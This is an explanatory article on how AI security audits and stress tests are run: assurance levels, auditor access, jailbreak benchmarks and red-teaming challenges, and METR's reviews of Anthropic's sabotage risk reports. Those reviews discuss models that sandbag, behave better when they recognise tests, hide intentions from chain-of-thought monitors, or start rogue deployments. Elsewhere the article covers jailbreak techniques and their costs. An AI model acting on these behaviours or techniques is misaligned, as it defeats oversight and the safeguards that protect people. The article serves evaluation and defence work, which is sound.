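# Security audits and stress tests of AI systems: how they are run and repeated, when a weakness justifies withdrawal, and whether the results should be public

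## What an audit, a stress test and a certificate are

A security audit or stress test of an AI system is an organised search for weaknesses. The developer, an outside firm or a government institute tries to find out how the system fails before someone malicious does. The systems in question are mostly general-purpose chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to answer almost any request in words. What counts as a weakness depends on the system. For example, a public chatbot might explain how to culture a pathogen, or a shop's AI assistant might give away the shop's money.

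Security audits and stress tests of AI systems draw on three older practices. The use of an outside examiner comes from financial auditing, in which an auditor reports a conclusion to people who cannot inspect the books themselves. The use of deliberate attacks comes from penetration testing, in which authorised experts attack a computer network to find weaknesses to repair. The use of extreme scenarios comes from bank stress tests, in which supervisors calculate whether a bank would survive a severe recession.

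### Models, systems and safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as filters and a chat window. Testing a model alone therefore does not show whether the system's other components work.

Suppose an online shoe shop puts an assistant on its website. The model comes from an AI company. The shop has added written instructions that set out its refund policy, a link to the order records, and a tool that lets the assistant pay refunds of up to £200 without asking a clerk. The system consists of the model and these additions, and customers use the model only as part of that system.

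A safeguard is any measure that keeps a system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, such as the shop's £200 ceiling. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. An email spam filter is a familiar example. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to decide whether its Fable 5 model should allow, monitor or block prompts about hacking, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026).

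A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that release only minor misbehaviour from those that release a wide range of harmful outputs, but acknowledges that the field has no agreed way to grade them. The difference can matter a great deal. In June 2026, after reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the model and Anthropic cut off all public access. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the severity was still disputed, with Anthropic describing the flaw as potentially "narrow, non-universal".

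### Measuring, attacking, auditing, certifying

An evaluation measures what a system does. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A stress test is an attempt to make the system fail, under attack or in extreme conditions. It is usually called red-teaming when people or programs play the attacker.

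Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran both an evaluation and a stress test with the same requests. They put 264 hazardous requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, to eight systems whose models anyone can download, then disguised the requests with known jailbreak techniques and asked again. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% in the evaluation to 18.65% in the stress test, and the gap of 7.57 percentage points measures how much the attacks reduced safety. Three of the larger systems, however, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it contained.

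Maple and colleagues also distinguish a hazard, which is a kind of harm, from an attack, which is the means of causing it. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. In the shoe shop, the same role-play might get a user an unearned refund or a stranger's home address.

An audit examines a system or company against stated claims or standards and ends in a reported conclusion. Auditors may use evaluations and stress tests as evidence, along with documents and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation against relevant standards. If the shoe shop claims that a classifier reads every message, an auditor can verify that, but if the shop makes no claims, the auditor needs a standard from somewhere else.

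A certificate is a short statement by an auditor or certification body that a named system or company met a named standard on a given date. A car's inspection sticker, for example, records that the brakes worked on the day of the inspection. A certificate therefore requires a standard, and standards for AI systems are scarce. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard or certification. About two thirds of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals, so the figure reflects a young research literature more than the practice of working auditors.

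Some sources use these words differently. Bengio and colleagues allow a company to audit itself, whereas *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* requires an audit to be independent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for the whole process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a list of safety pledges at a meeting with President Trump. According to NPR, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves open whether anyone will reach a conclusion or only take measurements.

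### Limited and reasonable assurance

An assurance level is how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the access and time the auditor had. Accountants use two levels, reasonable and limited assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013), their international standard for examining anything other than past financial accounts, defines both by "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows less work and a higher risk, but the work must still raise readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than trivial.

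The wording of an auditor's conclusion shows the level of assurance. After reasonable-assurance work, the shoe shop's auditor would write that in her opinion the assistant follows the refund policy in all material respects. After limited-assurance work, she would write only that nothing had come to her attention to suggest otherwise. Neither conclusion is a guarantee, because the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to zero, as ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, points out.

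Limited assurance also covers a wide range of work. According to FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, reasonable assurance takes about as much effort as an audit of financial statements, and limited assurance ranges from just below that to just above the minimum, where the work raises readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. A reader therefore has to check the list of procedures to learn what the auditor did. This is the usual situation in AI. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI companies, equate reasonable assurance with the second, and place the best practice of January 2026 at the first.

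### Why a learned system differs from ordinary software

A conventional program usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so a tester who finds a bug can show it to anyone. A programmer can then remove the bug by correcting the faulty line.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a jailbreak prompt that fails once may work when it is sent again. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a paper on red-teaming AI programs that carry out tasks, therefore treats jailbreak testing as a matter of how often a model fails and under which rewordings, rather than whether a particular flaw is present. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, somebody who tries once has a 1% chance of success, and somebody who tries a hundred times has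 a chance of about 63%.

Fixing one failure also rarely fixes the whole class. A developer who trains a model against one phrasing may leave similar phrasings still working. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant, so the company tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to produce. Anthropic was under fire over a jailbreak and had an obvious motive for saying this, but the results of Maple and colleagues suggest the same, at least for downloadable models. The techniques that pushed unsafe answers up to 18.65% were already widely known, and they still worked.

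Behaviour also changes with each update, sometimes even when the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests between models can make a system easier or harder to misuse, so an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### From scope to repetition

An audit with consequences follows a sequence of steps: scope, access, test, finding, severity rating, decision, certificate, publication and repetition. The shoe shop can go through all of them.

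**Scope.** The shop and its auditor agree on what to examine and against which standard. For example, a retailers' association might have a code with two requirements: nobody can talk an assistant into a forbidden refund of more than £25 without a clerk's approval, and nobody can obtain another customer's order details. The audit covers the website assistant as it stands on 1 June. It excludes the shop's telephone assistant, which has a higher refund ceiling, so even a spotless result would not be evidence about that assistant.

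An auditor with access only to the chat window has the same information as a thief. The shop could also provide the written instructions, the logs of past conversations, and a version with the classifier switched off. The auditor could use that version to work out how much the classifier contributes.

The auditor first runs an evaluation, in which the assistant handles 496 of 500 ordinary refund requests correctly. In the stress test that follows, her staff pose as dishonest customers. One of them writes that he is a store manager running a training exercise and that the parcel has already come back. Six of 50 attempts with this story end in a £200 refund. Another 1,000 attempts, all aimed at other people's orders, fail.

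A **finding** is a record of a weakness, precise enough for someone else to reproduce it. Here it consists of the prompt, the system's version and settings, and the count of six successes in 50.

A **severity rating** measures how much harm a weakness makes possible and how easily. The auditor rates the manager story high because it takes no skill and, at a success rate of 12%, brings in an average of £24 per attempt. She would have given a low rating if her staff had only got the assistant to write rude limericks.

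**Decision.** The shop can fix the weakness, restrict the system, or withdraw it, which means ending general access temporarily or permanently and sending customers back to an email form. It first tries to fix the weakness by training the classifier on examples of the manager story. On the retest, that story fails all 50 times, but a variant in which the customer claims to be the courier works twice in 50 attempts. So the shop also requires a clerk to approve any refund above £25, which makes the courier story worth £1 per attempt on average. No wording can get round this limit because ordinary code outside the model enforces it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers also test, fix and retest a model before they decide whether to release it.

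In the **certificate**, the auditor states with limited assurance that the website assistant met the association's code on 1 July. She can point to the line of program code that enforces the refund rule, but for the protection of customers' data her evidence is that 1,000 attempts to obtain it failed and nothing came to her attention to suggest a breach. The code allows the assistant to pass even though a patient thief can still occasionally collect £25.

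**Publication.** The shop receives the full report. Everyone else sees at most a redacted report, which leaves out confidential or dangerous details. The courier story is dangerous because it still works. Maple and colleagues similarly published overall grades and pooled rates but kept the attack prompts for authorised reviewers.

**Repetition.** In August the AI company replaces the model with a newer one. This is a material change, meaning one large enough to make the earlier conclusion unreliable, because the 1,000 failed attempts were made on a different system. The auditor has to run the attacks again, beginning with the courier, even though the shop has changed nothing and the certificate is still on its website.

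## What auditors examine and how much they are allowed to see

The shoe shop has one AI assistant and one set of rules for it. A company that develops AI models has dozens of models and variants, many of which the public never uses. It also has data centres that run the models and managers who decide which ones to release. An auditor of such a company has to choose what to examine and then get the company to show it.

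### Models, hardware and governance

Brundage and colleagues divide the company into three parts. Models and systems include the public chatbot and any unreleased models, cheaper variants and versions built for a single customer, each with its own filters and instructions. Computing hardware matters because training a powerful model takes a lot of it, so a company that can account for how it used its chips is unlikely to have done a large training run without disclosing it. A company that can't may have lost track of its own activities or be hiding some of them. Governance covers who can approve or stop a release, how staff respond to incidents, and whether the people who write the safety documents have a reason to make them sound reassuring.

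Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, use a similar division for auditors who report to a company's own board. They consider tests of the model the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but also the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. Checks on logging, monitoring and access controls cost less and stay valid for longer. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but one reason for them is hard to dispute. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does not stop a thief from copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

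### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can examine one part of a company correctly and still give readers a false impression of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

**Portfolio blindness** means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. METR made no mistake here, but readers would be wrong to treat the review as a verdict on all of Anthropic's models.

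**Configuration drift** can spoil a test even while it is under way. Brundage and colleagues report that when their servers are overloaded, companies sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed model without telling evaluators. An evaluator may therefore publish results from two different models as if they came from one.

An AI system can be unsafe even when each part looks safe on its own. Criminals have split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and sent them through several accounts. Each conversation would pass inspection, so an auditor has to check whether the company can connect the accounts. Examining only the model can also overstate the risk, since strong filters and monitoring can make a system fairly safe even if the model has worrying abilities.

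**Boundary mismatch** means strong security around the product and weak security around the model's weights. A company may check every customer's login, limit the number of requests and watch for abuse, yet keep the weights on a poorly guarded server. Someone who steals them doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can run the model without the company's filters. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two leading companies.

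Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, though they admit this is hard. They also say that abstraction errors are not rare, and support this with plausible mechanisms and some real cases rather than a count.

### What each kind of access reveals

With **black-box access**, an auditor sends requests to a system and reads the answers. One working example is enough to prove that the system can do something dangerous. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the auditor may have missed the right prompt, or a classifier may have blocked an answer that the model was able to give.

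**Grey-box access** adds a partial view of how the system reached its answer. The auditor may see the chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it replies, or the probability it gave to each possible next word. The probabilities can show that the model almost complied with a request it refused, which a black-box tester would learn only by sending the same request many times. The chain of thought can show that the model classed the prompt as a likely test, or that it deliberately gave a poor answer, which researchers call sandbagging.

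**White-box access** lets auditors inspect the model's weights, design and activations (the internal signals it produces while processing a request). They can then look for aims or abilities that never appear in the model's output.

An auditor needs documents, logs, training data and interviews to learn what the company did, even if she has full access to the model. Brundage and colleagues group these sources as "outside-the-box" access. Training data can show whether the model was trained on the test questions, and release records can show whether a manager overruled the safety team. The auditor can check the documents by asking staff whether anyone follows the written procedure. A signed statement from management is the easiest evidence to obtain and the weakest, because the auditor is taking the company's word.

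The same category includes the ability to train the model further and access to versions without the usual safeguards. Auditors need these versions to estimate the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed.

In January 2026 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, often the same access as any customer. Those who could test a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days. For some, request limits were too low for thorough testing. British and American government institutes and two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, had received more access in a few pilot projects.

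### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use these differences in access to define four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and can rule out more kinds of error. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasibility as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
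| 2: moderate | Several months or more | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if major investment begins soon |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, if major investment begins soon |

**Level 1** audits focus on one system. The auditors test several versions of it, with the classifiers on and off, and may see its chain of thought and word probabilities. They read a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key staff. They can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. They will probably miss abilities that take skilled prompting to reveal, and they cannot detect a hidden system or a deliberate lie. A typical conclusion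 would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

**Level 2** extends to several systems and the company's wider practices. Auditors get grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company used its chips. They interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, and read the full safety case, the company's structured argument that a system is safe.

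Auditors repeat some of the company's tests to find out whether it ran them as described, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This exposes sloppiness, selectively reported results, and policies that nobody follows. An auditor could conclude that she had reproduced the company's tests and that staff had followed the release procedure. But she would still be assuming that her samples were representative and that nobody was actively deceiving her, so she could miss secret training runs and sophisticated fraud.

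**Level 3** gives auditors white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any part of the company. They watch major decisions as the company makes them, and automated tools alert them when a model's behaviour changes. They can detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the records of chip use are good enough. The sample conclusion is that those records show no hidden run above an agreed size. Tampering with the monitoring tools or the chips, or collusion between several parties, could still fool an auditor.

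**Level 4** is for a company the auditor expects to cheat at every opportunity. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and chips produce signed evidence of what they are running. Auditors destroy a sample of the chips to look for tampering, and employees can earn a reward for reporting undeclared computing power.

Brundage and colleagues borrow these ideas from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need them to check each other's compliance with an agreement. Auditors could then confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an undiscovered flaw in the cryptography.

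In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead. These levels are a proposal and, unlike the accountants' two levels, have no backing from a regulator or professional body.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

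Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so this classification is not fully independent. But the published record is detailed enough for readers to judge for themselves.

The report under review was Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It covers the risk that a model will, on its own initiative, contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a flaw in a program or corrupting its successors' training data. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

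They relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that it made too many mistakes on long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying out such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025, and METR's review appeared on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff read the full report, including passages removed from the public version, and a critical review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. They also saw sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. They could question Anthropic's staff and talk to Apollo Research, which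 had tested an early version of the model.

METR also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing about deception or other misconduct in its chain of thought. Such penalties can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of the text while still acting on them, so a monitor that reads the text will miss them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR learned this by questioning the company in detail, and could hardly have learned it by testing the model.

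In the end METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It still had three significant objections, down from six in an earlier draft of the review, although it thought none of them overturned the conclusion:

- The model might pursue a bad aim without ever writing about it, so a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed.
- The model might recognise a test without any visible reasoning and behave better than usual, which would undermine the results of Anthropic's behavioural tests.
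- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data.

METR based part of its confidence on Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but it could not verify the figure. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts. By publication it had interviewed only one volunteer, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview would offer little protection against a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers.

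METR read the removed passages and judged the removals reasonable and accurately marked, an assurance that Anthropic could not credibly have given the public alone. Anthropic had the right to inspect the review before publication to prevent leaks of confidential information, and it asked for no changes. Anthropic's answers to METR's list remain unpublished.

### Reviews in 2026

METR repeated the exercise in March 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages missing from the public version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had stronger reservations about the evidence. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do unsupervised was a small survey of its own employees, and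 METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch new abilities. METR also thought the model might have recognised some of the behavioural tests as tests.

In private correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

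METR also said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was available to anyone, but an auditor who has to give an opinion before a release doesn't have it, so the same access would have supported a weaker conclusion.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running inside the company without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly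 resistant to discovery and shutdown.

This came closer to level 2, because METR looked at companies rather than single released models and drew on findings from an embedded red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, but the assessment window was only four weeks. Under the terms, a company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR mentioned removed information only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

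### Deep access and the risk of theft

Companies have a serious reason to refuse deeper access, because every outsider who handles confidential material is another person a spy could bribe or a thief could target. A company cannot undo the theft of its model weights. An auditor who works for several developers might also reveal one company's methods to another. Privacy law or export controls may forbid the company to share certain material. Gomez and colleagues accept that technical information improves an audit but also increases the security risk.

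The danger depends on what the auditor needs to see. METR made its discovery about training pressure from written answers, and it does not list model weights among the evidence for its 2025 review. Some of the secrets are also less closely held than the objection suggests. Anthropic had made the text removed from its Opus 4.6 sabotage report generally available to its technical employees, so showing it to a few outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement adds little exposure.

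For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors look without letting them take anything away:

- **On-site work.** Auditors use the company's premises or monitored computers that the company has issued. This needs no new technology, but it does need careful vetting of staff, which makes it hard to expand. Supervisors of the largest banks and of American nuclear plants go further and place people permanently inside.
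- **Clean rooms.** A clean room is an isolated digital space where a small team analyses confidential files. Companies already use them in merger negotiations, when rivals must assess each other's businesses before they know whether the deal will go ahead. An AI company could adopt the same arrangement.
- **Divided access.** Several auditors each see one part of the sensitive material, so a single leak reveals less. The disadvantage is that none of them may notice when safe parts make an unsafe whole.
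- **Secure enclaves.** A protected area of a chip runs the auditor's test on the company's model and releases only the agreed result. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with PySyft, a program from the organisation OpenMined, but by January 2026 only with small models that were not in commercial use.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** This is a cryptographic method of proving a statement about private data without revealing the data. It is still too demanding of computing power for practical use at scale.

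Enclaves also protect the auditor. Companies often decline to promise not to train their models on an evaluator's questions, and training on them makes the next test worthless.

The security objection is therefore strongest against giving auditors their own copy of the weights, and much weaker against giving them documents, interviews and supervised work on site. Levels 1 and 2 rely largely on methods that other industries already use. Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to inspect the weights of the most valuable models, and the technology that would make this safe has so far worked only on small models.

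Secure access also cannot show that a company has disclosed everything. An enclave protects the model the company puts into it, but the auditor still has to find out whether the company has another one. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for all of the company's chip use and rewarding employees who report what it left out.

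## How a stress test is designed and run

After obtaining access to a system and before attacking it, an auditor chooses which attacker to imitate, which safeguards to leave on and what will count as a success. Different choices can give very different results for the same system, so readers need to know them to interpret the final number.

### The attacker and the harm

The tester begins by describing the person she wants to stop and the harm that person wants to cause. In the shoe shop, this is a dishonest customer who wants a refund. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it is someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. After consulting outside specialists, Anthropic assumed that such a person would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months.

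If that is right, a jailbreak that yields a single answer does little damage. Universal jailbreaks are the dangerous kind, so Anthropic's testers looked for those. Anthropic admits the assumption could be wrong, because someone might get a useful plan from a short conversation and carry it out without further help. It considered this less likely and left it out of its main analysis, so its results are weaker evidence about that kind of attacker.

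### Skill, time and number of attempts

The tester also sets the attacker's skill and time budget, because safeguards that stop a novice may fail against an expert with a week to spend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, that time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have missed the improvement.

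The number of attempts matters too. Many benchmarks score the answer to a single message. *Proprietary Problems* (Cisco, 2026) argues that such tests understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. Cisco sells AI security products and profits from such worries, but an attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed at least once.

For an AI agent, the budget is mostly the amount of computing it can use. In 2026 AISI raised its usual caps on this amount during tests, which changed how capable the agents appeared and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

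### Which safeguards to leave on

A test of the complete system shows what a customer could get out of it. A tester who switches the safeguards off learns what the model could do if all of them failed. She can also test them one at a time to find out which ones make a difference.

In 2025, Anthropic tested its classifiers separately, using known jailbreak techniques to turn 25 harmful biology questions into about 10,000 disguised examples. The classifiers blocked either the question or the answer in 99.7% of them. Because the techniques were known, this figure is only weak evidence about how the classifiers would handle new techniques.

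The tester also has to check that customers will get the version she tested. Anthropic's large public test, described below, used earlier classifiers. The ones it later put into service were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat.

### Where the attacks come from

A fixed set of prompts is the cheapest source of attacks. Every system faces the same prompts, so the results are easy to compare and the test is easy to repeat. But the set goes out of date, and a developer who gets hold of it can train a model to pass.

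Human experts can adapt to the system they are testing, which makes them better at finding unknown weaknesses. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model with classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

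Participants received feedback from an automatic grader on how good their answers were. Those who succeeded on the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker with a basic scientific education would have no such grader and might not notice that an answer was wrong, so in this respect the challenge was easier than a real attack.

A bounty keeps people searching for weaknesses after a system is on sale. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, with more money for attacks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. It calculated that somebody who needed 50 hours to win the top prize would earn $520 an hour. Criminals might pay more, so Anthropic paid contractors to watch for jailbreaks on the black market and planned to reconsider its rewards if prices there were higher.

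Computers can also search for attacks. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of four leading models. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, and a program recombined these into new attacks and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI reported the result as the amount an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with the same tools.

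An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Attacking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The search also covered only combinations of known techniques. Five months earlier, AISI had published a different automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the $14,000 figure applies to one search method, and an attacker using another might pay less.

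### What counts as failure, and who decides

The tester should define failure before she starts. Otherwise she can classify a half-useful answer in whichever way suits her client. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Anthropic's challenge required all eight answers to reach a passing score.

Anthropic based the scoring on how a model without safeguards answered the same questions. Graders listed details that appeared in many of the model's answers, such as a temperature or a purification step, and gave participants a point for each one they included. Two of the questions had a passing score of 4. The model averaged 9.6 on one and 4.4 on the other, so participants could pass the first with less than half of the model's average score but needed nearly all of it to pass the second.

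Participants' answers usually scored lower than the unguarded model's, so Anthropic concluded that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. It also acknowledged the simpler explanation that participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. On the question with the 4.4 average, participants' answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

The judge can be a person or another AI model. People are slow and expensive, so large tests mostly use models. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons in which a single language model judges every answer. This model receives the original request without the disguise, so that it can identify what the attacker wanted. MLCommons does not consider its error rates low enough for high-stakes decisions.

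### Recording, fixing and retesting

The tester records every prompt and answer, the time, the model version and the attack settings so that someone else can repeat the test. Goel and colleagues also recommend recording the version of the judge. If the judge changes between two tests, the score may improve only because the new judge is more lenient.

After a fix, the tester repeats the attack that worked and tries variations on it. Anthropic tested this procedure on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split into an older and a newer half. It generated variations on the older attacks, trained a new classifier on them, and tested it on the newer half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make the new classifier and another hour or two to test it.

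The fix also raised the share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. The attackers in the newer half had never faced the new classifier, and people who could experiment with it would probably do better than 0.53%.

### Three designs compared

MLCommons' benchmark, the red-teaming of Fable 5 and China's national standard for chatbots represent three different approaches.

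| | AILuminate jailbreak benchmark v0.5 | Fable 5 before its launch | China's GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | Downloadable models | Fable 5 with its safeguards | The model's unfiltered output |
| **Attacks** | 1,200 requests, disguised with known techniques | Thousands of hours of red-teaming | At least 1,000 questions from a larger bank |
| **Failure** | Each unsafe answer lowers the score | A universal jailbreak | More than 10% unsafe answers, or the wrong pattern of refusals |
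| **Result** | Average score fell from 79.89% to 60.07% | Nobody found one | Pass or fail |

Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models with 1,200 requests in 12 categories of harm, such as hate, violent crime and privacy. They used the same before-and-after method as Maple and colleagues, and disguised each request with every technique in their collection, including role-play, misdirection and translation into other languages.

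All 39 models gave safe answers less often under attack. The average share of safe answers fell by 19.81 percentage points, so unsafe answers roughly doubled, from 20% to 40%. MLCommons also gives each model one of five grades, and 35 models dropped at least one grade.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Every technique but one reduced at least one model's score by more than 30 points, yet the weakest technique made almost no difference on average. Since all techniques count equally, Goel and colleagues could have reported a larger drop by leaving out the weak ones. They kept the attacks secret so that developers could not train against them, but the 1,200 original requests were already public. A developer could have trained a model to refuse these requests in their plain form, which would inflate both the first score and the drop.

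All grades except the top one are relative to a reference model. A model is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference model, however unsafe that model is. The top grade allows no more than 0.1% unsafe answers, and none of the 39 models achieved it, even when not under attack.

Maple and colleagues used version 1.0 in 2026 and found a much smaller drop of 7.57 points. But they tested a different and much smaller set of models, so this is not evidence that AI systems have become harder to jailbreak.

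In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, red-teamers from the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none found a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model on the market.

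This was a much harder test than a fixed set of known attacks, but it is harder to interpret because Anthropic published only the total hours. Three thousand hours could mean 60 people who each worked for 50 hours, or 3,000 people who gave up after one. In the 2025 challenge, everyone who succeeded needed at least 33 hours, so the 60 people would be much more likely to find a weakness.

Anthropic and the US government defined failure differently. The government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered too narrow to count as a failure. The two had not agreed beforehand on what result would be bad enough to stop the release.

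China's standard sets numerical pass marks in advance. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services for the public. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and invasion of privacy. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of these risks.

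For this test, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each other risk. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and automated tools also judge the answers to at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must pass in each of the two checks.

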